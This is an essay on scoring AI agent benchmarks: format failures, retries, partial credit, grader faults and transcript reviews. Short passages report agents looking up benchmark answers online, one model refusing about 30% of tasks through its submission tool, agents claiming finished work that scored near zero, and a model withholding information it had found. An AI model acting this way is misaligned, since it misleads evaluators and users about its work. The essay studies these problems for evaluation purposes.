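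A retry measures different things depending on what the agent has to redo. If the agent keeps its finished work and only rewrites the output, repeated retries bring the measured score closer to the true score, because they make the output readable without changing whether the work is correct. Agent Q's score would end up between 54% and 79%.

If an agent has to redo the whole task after a format failure, it gets another chance to solve it. Suppose Q may make up to three new attempts after an unreadable one, and each attempt is readable with probability 0.75 and, if readable, correct with probability 0.72. The chance that at least one of four attempts is readable is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%, so Q's measured success rate is 0.996 × 0.72, or 71.7%. This is almost the same as the 72% Q gets if the evaluators leave out its unparsed runs. Agent P gets no new attempts, because its wrong answers are readable.

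The score is less generous when format failures fall mostly on hard tasks. In the version with easy and hard halves, the same three retries give Q about 62%, because the hard tasks stay in the total. So retries of this kind are less misleading than exclusion, but they still give an agent with poor formatting more attempts than its competitors get.

Retries do little harm if every agent has the same allowance, the error message reveals nothing about the right answer, and the user's software would retry in the same way. A message such as "not valid JSON" doesn't reveal anything about the answer, but a message that a total doesn't match could help the agent correct its work as well as its format.

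### What a format failure does to partial credit

All of these policies treat a run as a single result. When a task has several checkpoints, evaluators also have to decide how much credit the run loses for a format failure.

Suppose each task has ten equally weighted checkpoints, and the last one requires a readable final output. An agent does all the work in every run, but in 20% of runs its output is malformed and it loses that checkpoint.

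| Treatment of the malformed runs | Mean partial credit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| They lose one checkpoint of ten | 0.98 | 80% |
| They lose all credit | 0.80 | 80% |
| The evaluators leave them out | 1.00 | 100% |

If 20% of runs would have been complete but for a format failure at one checkpoint worth 10% of the credit, the success rate falls by 20 points and mean partial credit by 2. In general, if a share g of all runs would have been complete but for a checkpoint of weight w, the success rate falls by g and mean partial credit by g × w. With 27 equal checkpoints, the same 20% of runs would lower mean partial credit by 0.7 points, which most evaluators would take for noise.

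Format failures can therefore make partial credit and success rate rank two agents differently, even when the work they deliver is equally good. The agent above has a higher mean partial credit than one that formats every output correctly but leaves 15% of its tasks untouched (0.98 to 0.85), but a lower success rate (80% to 85%). The order on success would reverse if the first agent's harness repaired more than a quarter of its malformed outputs.

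In the second row of the table, the grader parses each output before scoring it. Both measures then fall by 20 points, and the loss is easy to see, but mean partial credit no longer distinguishes a misspelt field from an empty run. In the third row, the agent scores perfectly on both measures, and only the number of graded runs would show that a fifth of the outputs are missing.

A fault in a grader had the same uneven effect in *AgentTime*. One *OSWorld 2.0* task gives 0.2 of its credit to a model's check of an exported video. The evaluators had not set the access key for this check, so the grader skipped it in all nine runs, and none could score above 0.8. This lowered each agent's average over its 48 *OSWorld 2.0* runs by at most 1.25 points. Under strict scoring, however, all three of each agent's runs of this task failed automatically, which could lower the agent's success rate by up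 to 6.25 points.

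## How large format losses are, and whether they belong in a capability score

How evaluators score unreadable outputs matters little if they are rare. Recent measurements range from 0.3% of runs, for the leading agents on one benchmark, to more than 60% of one model's answers to mathematics questions. Some studies tested agents and others tested single answers. They also measured different things. Some counted unreadable outputs, some measured the points lost, and one counted format errors among failed runs.

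### Format failures in agents' runs

*EverydayBench* tested agents and separated format failures from interrupted runs, which makes its figures unusually clean. The agent first works on the user's request, then receives a second message with the schema for a structured result. If a crash or the time limit interrupts either step, the evaluators repeat the run. If the agent completes both steps but its output is missing, is unreadable or violates the schema, the run scores zero.

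The benchmark's failure analysis compares four high-scoring configurations with six cheap ones, which had a median cost below $0.15 per task. The high-scoring group had one format failure in 308 runs (0.3%), and the cheap group had 33 in 462 (7.1%). These counts exclude agents that ran out of time, so the rates would be higher if every missing output counted as a format failure.

The cheap configurations differ widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 9 of the 33 failures, in 77 runs. The next table gives the share of graded parts that each configuration lost to format errors, including smaller errors in outputs that were otherwise valid.

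| Model | Harness | Parts lost to format errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen Code | 14.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Code | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen Code | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Goose | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pi | 4.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | 1.2% |
| Four high-scoring configurations | Claude Code or Codex | 1.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about twice as much to format failures in Qwen Code as in Pi. The harness may explain this, but the difference is only a few runs. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap agent, followed the format almost as reliably as the leaders.

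Format failures explain little of the gap in finished tasks, because most of the cheap group's failures were in the work itself. The high-scoring group passed 157 of 308 runs (51.0%) and the cheap group passed 92 of 462 (19.9%). Even if all 33 invalid runs had passed, the cheap group would have reached only 27.1%. At the pass rate of the group's valid runs, they would have added about seven passes, or 1.5 percentage points.

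Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *STAGE-Claw*. They gave 11 models 40 tasks on a computer with real files, email, calendar and reminders, and a program checked the final state of each task. A run passed if it scored more than 60 out of 100. Of the failed runs, 75.0% had an "invalid format".

The label covers wrong file names and missing details in a report as well as unreadable JSON, so format did not necessarily cause three quarters of the failures. The tasks also use strict schemas, fixed sort orders and rules for dates and capital letters to add difficulty, so they are likely to produce more errors of this kind than ordinary work.

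More importantly, one run can have several labels. The percentages for the seven labels add up to 445%, so failed runs had an average of 4.45 labels each. The most common label, at 95.4%, was tool failure, meaning the agent's changes to the calendar, notes, reminders or email were missing, incomplete or in the wrong place. At most 4.6% of the failed runs can therefore have had a format error without a tool failure. If an agent misnamed its report and also never created the calendar event, renaming the report would not make the run pass.

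To find out how many failures format errors caused, evaluators would have to correct those errors in each failed run, grade it again and count the runs that now pass. They would also need to know how often successful runs contain the same errors. If 75% of the successful runs also had a format error, labeling a failed run with one would not help explain why it failed.

### Points lost on single answers

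In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) graded the same replies twice to measure how many points models lose because of format. They used the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The models gave single answers to 14 tasks. The prompt asked for a JSON list or one answer per line, without numbering or Markdown.

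The grader compares each line with the line in the same position in the answer key, so a missing or extra line near the top can cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with the overlap in characters. After the first grading, a script removed item labels, Markdown and similar clutter, and the grader scored the replies again.

| Model | Tasks in the expected line format, before cleaning | Score before | Score after | Change |
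|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 14 | 61.0 | 75.1 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 of 14 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 of 14 | 49.6 | 56.4 | +6.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13 of 14 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 of 14 | 36.9 | 41.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12 of 14 | 35.9 | 39.2 | +3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 of 14 | 30.5 | 45.0 | +14.5 |
| Command A+ | 14 of 14 | 16.5 | 19.4 | +2.9 |

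Across all 15 models in this comparison, the change ranged from −0.1 to +14.5 points. GLM-5.2 overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, and Gemini overtook GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez and colleagues sent the two best frontier models to the Olympiad's official jury, and on the uncleaned scores they would have sent GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Gemini. The jury gave Gemini 60.5 points, enough for a silver medal.

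The table also shows that parse rate is a poor guide to the number of points lost. Four models had the expected line format on 13 of 14 tasks, but one of them gained 14.1 points from cleaning and two gained nothing. Command A+ had the expected line format on every task and still gained 2.9 points. An answer can be on the right line but include a stray label that prevents an exact match.

The jury gave Claude 79.5 and Gemini 60.5, which are closer to their cleaned scores than to their original ones. This offers some support for the cleaned scores, but it isn't a direct check, because the jury also marked the models' explanations.

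On Linguini, an older set of Olympiad problems, cleaning the outputs raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 19.4 to 43.7 and moved it from ninth to third among 18 models. Gemini gained almost 25 points. But Sánchez and colleagues had developed the cleaning script on this set, so the smaller gains on the 2026 problems are a better estimate of how much cleaning raises scores on new outputs.

Some losses under a strict grader are not format losses. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) separates two kinds of error in single answers from 36 open models on 15 question sets. Each reply had to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. A parsing error occurs when the grading program finds no answer after these words. A matching error occurs when it finds the answer but compares it wrongly with the reference, for example by rejecting a correct answer because it is wordy.

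They used a large model's verdicts as the standard of correctness, and these agreed with human reviewers 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many points some of the models lost or gained under the rule-based grader, and the average change in their rank.

| Model and type of question | Parsing errors | Matching errors | Total | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | down 13.3 |
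| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | −2.6 | −7.7 | −10.3 | up 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | up 4.7 |
| Llama-3 1B, questions on a passage | −18.1 | −5.8 | −23.9 | down 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions on a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B was an exception. More than 60% of its mathematics answers were in a form the parser could not read. These failures lowered its score by 29.0 points, so fewer than half of the unreadable answers were correct.

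For the other large models in the table, most of the loss came from matching, so a better parser alone can't recover those points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their own judge. Using it only for unreadable answers raised the share of correct verdicts on multiple-choice questions from 88.8% to 90.5%, and using it for every answer raised the share to 97.7%. On mathematics, where parsing errors were more common, the share rose from 87.3% to 89.9% with the judge grading only unreadable answers, and to 93.9% with it grading every answer.

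### Evidence that format is not the main problem

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tracked format failures to rule them out as an explanation. They tested models over many turns but without tools, so the experiment falls between a single-answer test and an agent test. The prompt contains a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds that number to a running total and puts the new total between two tags.

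A reply counted as a format failure if it lacked the tags or had no whole number between them. This happened in roughly 10% of samples, and more often with Qwen3-8B. Sinha and colleagues concluded that format was not the main source of error. By the 15th turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had kept every total correct in fewer than half of its runs. Models did the lookups and the additions almost perfectly when tested on either one alone, so the difficulty was mostly in keeping the total up to date.

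A rate of 10% is still higher than the cheap agents' rate in *EverydayBench*. Both studies suggest that format failures can be common without being the main reason models fail. The linguistics results show that these failures can still determine which of two strong models ranks higher.

### Strict and lenient graders both make mistakes

A simple formula shows when grading errors change a ranking. Write p for the share of a model's answers that are correct, β for the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and α for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

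p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α = α + p × (1 − α − β)

If α and β are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the better model's lead shrinks but, apart from chance, doesn't reverse. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.20, a true lead of 10 points becomes 7.8. The ranking can change when α or β differs between models.

The results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fit this pattern. On questions about a passage, the three larger Gemma-3 models lost 28 to 31 points but dropped only one to four places in the ranking, because models from other families lost heavily too. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B lost almost 24 points and fell nearly 18 places, while the Gemma models lost practically no points.

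A lenient parser rejects fewer correct answers, but it may accept more wrong ones. Suppose an agent in the ledger task gives both −36.00 and −63.00 without choosing between them. A parser that searches the whole reply for the right amount would give it full marks. These errors help weak models most, because they give more wrong answers. If the parser accepts 5% of wrong answers (α = 0.05), a model that is right 20% of the time gains 4 percentage points, while one that is right 80% of the time gains 1.

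A language model used as the parser or judge can be more or less accurate than a rule-based grader, depending on the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several graders with their reference verdicts on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The rule-based grader matched them on 89.0% of the answers and Gemma-3 12B on 99.4%. But the small Qwen3-0.6B matched them on only 50.2%, and JudgeLM 33B, a model made for judging, on 65.4%.

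*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also compared ways of extracting multiple-choice answers with human judgment. Traditional methods often underestimated the models, while extractors based on language models made systematic errors. The paper also describes a trade-off between prompting for a strict answer format, which makes extraction easier, and allowing free text, which gives the model more room to reason.

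### Does a required format make the answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring a format can make a model reason less well, in which case even a perfect parser can't recover the lost points. Models scored lower on reasoning tasks when answering in formats such as JSON than in free text, and stricter formats caused larger losses. Parsing errors were too rare to explain these losses. On some classification tasks, the format helped.

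One cause of the format loss was the order of the JSON fields. In a task about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its answer before its reasoning when it had to produce JSON, so the reasoning could not influence the answer.

The company dottxt, which develops the constrained-decoding tool Outlines, objected in a reply called *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for free text and structured output differed in more than format. With better-matched prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with structured output than without it on three of the reasoning tasks. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but the objection is sound, because a comparison of formats needs prompts that are otherwise the same.

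Later results are mixed. As the section on parsing described, enforcing a schema hardly changed accuracy in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, while Ferguson and colleagues found both a large loss and a large gain.

Sánchez and colleagues also ran an open competition alongside their tests of frontier models. Teams submitted small models that had to solve the Olympiad problems on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes. Ten teams submitted versions both with and without JSON output, and the JSON versions scored 4.66 points lower on average, a large drop given that the winning score was 19.8. But teams could change other things between versions, and some of the loss may come from JSON that the teams' own scripts failed to read, so the result can't be attributed to worse reasoning.

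Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also lowered scores by 1.55 points across 25 teams in this competition. Sánchez and colleagues explain that the reasoning made answers harder to extract and used up the limited time. The best format for a given model can therefore depend on the parser and the time limit.

The running-total experiment shows more clearly how a format can do harm. None of the models could reliably handle even two words in one turn when they had to reply with the total alone, but all of them could when they were allowed to reason first. Sinha and colleagues also found that models told to reason stopped doing so after a few turns if the conversation so far contained only short formatted answers. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation solved this.

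In these experiments, the harm came from leaving no room for reasoning before the answer, and the tags themselves did little. A schema that asks for reasoning before the result, or a model that reasons before it starts the formatted output, should avoid much of this harm. The harm should also be small in a job like the ledger task, where the agent finds and corrects the mistake before it writes the JSON.

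### Should a format failure count against the agent?

The practical case for counting format failures comes from companies that use agents. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies to build the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval*, which include investment reports, purchasing decisions and schedules for clinical trials. One of the six kinds of failure they describe is a reasonable analysis in a format that the next step of the customer's work can't use. For the customer, an unusable file may be little better than a bad analysis. The paper's account is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

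Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, by contrast, accept that following a format is a useful ability but argue that it "should not confound" the measurement of others, such as mathematics or reading. The linguistics competition is an example of this confounding. Of its 46 teams, 34 wrote rules to extract answers from their models' replies, and the leading teams put much of their effort into parsers. The winner more than doubled the score of the organisers' strongest example, which used the same model, mostly through better decoding and handling of the output. Such engineering is useful, but the higher score is weak evidence of how well a model can work out the grammar of a language.

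Which argument is stronger depends on whether the instructions state the format and whether anything besides the grader needs it.

| | Later software needs the format | Only the grader needs the format |
|---|---|---|
| **The instructions state it** | The agent failed to deliver usable work | The agent ignored an instruction, but its work may be good |
| **The instructions leave it out** | The work is unusable, but the instructions may be to blame | The zero reflects a fault in the test |

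If a payroll program reads the JSON, the misspelt field in the ledger task belongs in the top left cell, so it should count as a failure in a success rate.

The Olympiad problems belong in the top right. The prompt ruled out numbering and Markdown, so a model that used them did not follow the instructions. But no later program needed the answers, and the jury could read them easily. Cleaning the replies before grading makes sense in a benchmark of linguistic reasoning, but in a benchmark of instruction following it would hide the failures the test is supposed to measure.

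Whether format failures belong in a capability score is harder to decide for *EverydayBench*. The benchmark states its schema, but the schema exists mainly so that programs can check costs, dates and sources. Someone who asked for a studio to rent could still use a readable recommendation if the accompanying JSON lacked a field. Some of the invalid runs delivered no file, while others broke only the schema. The 7.1% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often format alone left users with nothing they could use.

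Unstated formats are common in real work. Lu and colleagues found that customers leave out requirements they consider obvious, and deliberately kept some of this vagueness in their tasks. A new employee who wasn't told the format would look at last month's report or ask a colleague. If an agent can do the same and doesn't, the failure is partly its fault. If it has no earlier report and nobody to ask, a zero mostly reflects a wrong guess.

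There is no good reason to count a format failure against the agent when neither the instructions nor any later software requires the format. The rejected "96.12" in the first section is an example, if nothing in the task called for more decimal places.

The fairest parser for a benchmark meant to measure finished work is the one the customer would use. If the payroll program removes code fences before it reads a file but rejects unknown field names, the grader should do the same.

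## Checks and reports that make both kinds of loss visible

Testing the grader or investigating low scores revealed two faults described earlier, a label that caused correct answers to score zero and a missing access key that capped a task's score. Most such tests take little effort. Some don't require an agent, and others reuse outputs that the evaluation has already saved.

### Grading known submissions before testing

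Before any agent runs, evaluators can give the grader a submission they know to be correct. Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *BIABench* for 16 tasks in which agents analyse microscope images from published biology studies. They submitted each study's own results as if an agent had produced them. The score was about 1.0 on all 15 tasks that have a file of reference results. A score well below 1 would have meant that no agent could get full marks, however good its work.

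They also submitted an empty folder, and then a folder with only a report of a complete analysis that nobody had run. Both got an outcome score of 0 on every task. The benchmark uses a model judge to score the process separately, and the judge gave the invented report no process score because it found no evidence for any item on its checklist.

Some graders would fail the empty-run test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on WildClawBench in which the agent read the chapter it had to summarise and then stopped. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grader still gave it a perfect score. An empty run would also expose smaller amounts of unearned credit, such as the 0.2 points an idle agent gets under Ye and colleagues' formula.

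*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated Indian office tasks, adds scripted agents that read nothing and always refuse or always give the most common answer. None of them should solve more than 25% of the tasks. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant-payment system, the empty and refusing agents solved none and the most-common-answer agent solved two. On a public set of tax tasks, a careless scripted agent that read everything but made two slips scored 80%, so a high score there is weak evidence of careful work.

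Evaluators can also check that the score falls when they break something on purpose. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a scripted agent that replayed the right answers passed 200 of 200 runs, while a perfect agent behind a deliberately corrupted module passed 0 of 15.

For the ledger task, five submissions would cover most of this:

| Submission | Expected strict score | What a different score would reveal |
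|---|---|---|
| Correct entry and correct JSON | 1 | No agent can get full marks |
| No entry and no output | 0 | An idle agent earns credit |
| No entry, but JSON with the right values | 0 | The grader trusts the report and never checks the ledger |
| Correct entry, with `-63` in the JSON instead of `-63.00` | 1 | The grader compares text instead of numbers |
| Correct entry, with the JSON in a code fence | 0 if the instructions forbid fences, otherwise 1 | The parser and the instructions disagree |

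The last two rows matter because a reference solution tests only the answer format its author used. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" would have given full marks to the reference value, "96.124991…".

### Rescoring saved outputs

After testing, evaluators can run a second, more lenient parser on the saved outputs. Garware and Zisad did this with their security-log answers, and Sánchez and colleagues did much the same by cleaning the replies before regrading them. A difference between the two parsers' scores shows that the score depends on the parser, but not which parser is right. To find that out, somebody has to read a sample of the outputs on which the parsers disagree, including any answers that only the lenient one accepted.

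Recomputing a ranking under other weights, as Peng and colleagues did, takes almost no extra work if the benchmark saves the result of every check, but it can't reveal a requirement that no check covers.

Publishing a pass rate beside a mean score is useful even if the scoring weights stay the same. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, compares each run's final score with a human solution's score. A run passes only if every metric clears its threshold. Most runs that beat the human's final score missed at least one threshold, while some passing runs scored no higher than the human.

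Readers can recompute an average only if they know what happened to every run. Pan and colleagues give each run one of four end states: the agent delivered a required file, ended without one, crashed, or was refused by the model provider's safety filter. Their averages leave out the refused runs. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol has a mean outcome of 0.65 and Opus 5 has 0.63, but all three of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on one task were refused. If that task counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean falls to 0.61 and Opus 5 leads. *FrontierCS 2* instead counts two refused runs of Gemini 4 Argon as failures.

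*AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluations, assigns each case one of seven statuses and automatically reports the success rate both over all cases and over decided cases only. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list, for each benchmark, the runs that left nothing to grade, so readers can see where outputs went missing.

### What transcripts reveal

Rescoring can't show why an agent never wrote a file or why it chose the wrong format, so somebody has to read the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and tool calls.

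In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

Agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions, and CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. They met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks. Like the error labels of Liang and colleagues, these figures don't show how many runs would have passed without the broken instruction or the obstacle.

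AssistantBench instructs agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the harness instructed them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank, which lowered their accuracy. AssistantBench also instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld it because it was unsure the information was sufficient. A developer who saw only the scores would probably have tried to improve the agents' searching.

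The transcripts also gave reason to doubt some successes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. One harness for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark of Yao and colleagues, included real test examples in its prompt, so Kapoor and colleagues dropped that harness's results. Failures with the same score also differed in severity. For example, an agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit-card details.

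### How reliable automated transcript reading is

In July 2026, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how well language models find faults in benchmarks by reading transcripts. Their "scanners" are prompted models that look for four faults: ambiguous answer formats, access to the correct answers, tasks that an agent can guess, and broken tools. Each transcript gets a grade from 0 to 3. For answer formats, the grades mean:

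| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task states the required format precisely |
| 1 | The task states the format, but small ambiguities could confuse an agent |
| 2 | The format is unclear or missing |
| 3 | The ambiguity makes a functionally correct answer fail |

The ledger task would get a 0 because its instructions name the three fields. If the instructions had specified only "a JSON summary" and the parser had rejected a correct object with a field called `balance`, the task would get a 3.

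GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scanned 895 transcripts for format ambiguity. Human reviewers then graded 163 of them, chosen to include many that the scanners had flagged, and Mohl and colleagues reweighted the results to represent the full set. If grades of 2 and 3 count as faults, GPT-5.4 found 25% of the confirmed faults and Sonnet found 45%. Together they found 61%, but only about 30% of the transcripts that either one flagged had a confirmed fault. These estimates are rough because the reviewers confirmed only 20 faults. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

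Suppose a scanner catches a share s of the faulty transcripts and people dismiss its false alarms. If it finds nothing in n transcripts, evaluators can rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence when

(1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 75 transcripts with s = 0.8, which Mohl and colleagues assume for human readers, and about 120 with s = 0.5, which they assume for scanners. With s = 0.25, which they measured for GPT-5.4 on answer formats, it would take 239. The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not.

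The scanners and reviewers found format faults in widely used benchmarks. CORE-Bench often doesn't specify how many digits a number needs. One of its tasks is to give the colour of a line, and "blue" is accepted but "light blue" and the matching colour code are not. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, some reasonable fixes failed because hidden tests required particular directory names that weren't in the task description.

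CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, has a less serious case, which the reviewers gave a 1. The benchmark asks for JSON in the form `{'file_path': 'file_content'}` without saying whether `file_path` is a literal name or a placeholder. Claude Opus 4.6 first sent the literal name, then reread the instruction, sent the actual path and passed.

Reading transcripts can also explain outputs that parse successfully. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had used the submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. Those refusals would count as readable answers in a parse rate.

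Faults in the scoring program or the test environment often leave no trace in the transcript, so this method can't replace the known submissions. A transcript also isn't a reliable guide to whether the result is right. Pan and colleagues found 36 runs in which the agent delivered the required files and wrote its own closing message but scored below 0.1. In 32 of these runs, the agent claimed in that message that the task was complete. Across all their scored runs, the correlation between process and outcome was only 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs that scored near zero. A human expert's process ratings of 20 runs had a correlation of −0.03 with outcome.

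### Testing the success check itself

The program that decides end-to-end success can be wrong too, although the discussion so far has treated that measure as the one to trust. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares such a program to a test oracle, which in software testing decides whether a program ran correctly. An oracle always returns a verdict, which may not be valid.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. When the benchmarks' own rules passed a run, the experts agreed in 83.8% of cases. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rules accept only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so they reject a full sentence that names the park.

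The size of this loss varied between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites:

| Agent's model | Experts | Benchmark's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules score Claude 24 points lower than the experts do but Qwen only 4 points lower, which wrongly puts Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. The model judge also puts Qwen ahead, but because it overrates Qwen by 19 points. The percentages suggest about 78 tasks per agent, so Qwen's lead under the rules is probably only three tasks. That makes the change in ranking less certain than the large gap between the rules' scores and the experts'.

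Automated tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249 broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't give, and others were so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best model had already passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Removing them could therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

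Even sound tests may cover only part of what a user needs. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, the nonprofit research group METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and found that none could be merged into a project's main code without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes. The original work had taken people about 1.3 hours per task.

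In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects concerned reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of those. Dividing the agents' acceptance rates by this 68% allows for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. After that adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

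For a maintainer, passing these tests was closer to earning high partial credit than to finishing the task. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current agents.

### A worked report for two agents

Suppose two invented agents, E and F, each attempt the same 200 tasks once. The grader has passed the tests with known submissions, and unparsed runs get no credit. The report starts with counts:

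| Result | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96 | 110 |
| Partly complete | 70 | 20 |
| Failed, with a readable output | 30 | 30 |
| Unparsed | 4 | 40 |
| **All runs** | **200** | **200** |
| Average credit of partly complete runs | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96 / 200 = 48% | 110 / 200 = 55% |
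| 95% interval for the success rate | 41% to 55% | 48% to 62% |
| Mean partial credit | (96 + 70 × 0.70) / 200 = 0.725 | (110 + 20 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.610 |
| Parse rate | 196 / 200 = 98% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Conditional accuracy | 96 / 196 = 49% | 110 / 160 = 69% |
| Success rate if all unparsed work was correct | 100 / 200 = 50% | 150 / 200 = 75% |

The intervals use the formula p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 200), where p is the success rate. Agent F has the higher success rate and agent E the higher mean partial credit. A composite of the two metrics would rank E first unless success rate had a weight above 0.62.

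Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the report can compare them directly. Suppose 70 tasks were completed by both, 26 by E alone and 40 by F alone. F's lead is (40 − 26) / 200, or 7 points, with a standard error of

√(40 + 26 − 14² / 200) / 200 = 0.040

The 95% interval for F's lead in success rate runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the lead could be due to chance. E's lead of 0.115 in mean partial credit is more certain. Even if we treat the two agents' results as independent, its interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.20.

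The evaluators then read the 44 unparsed outputs. Of F's 40, 28 contain complete work in a malformed file, 8 contain partial work with an average credit of 0.60, and 4 are empty. Of E's 4, 2 contain complete work and 2 are empty.

| Measure after repairing the format | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98 / 200 = 49% | 138 / 200 = 69% |
| Mean partial credit | (98 + 70 × 0.70) / 200 = 0.735 | (138 + 28 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.774 |

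F now leads on both measures, so its lower mean partial credit came from its formatting. Its 20-point lead in success is too large to be due to chance, regardless of which tasks both agents completed.

Agent F is better for a user who reads the results themselves or whose software can repair malformed files. Agent E suits a user whose software would reject F's malformed files and who can easily finish partial work. If the software rejects malformed files and partial work is worthless, the original success rates apply, and 200 tasks are too few to choose between the agents. In that case, having the harness check F's output and request a corrected file makes more sense than running more tests.
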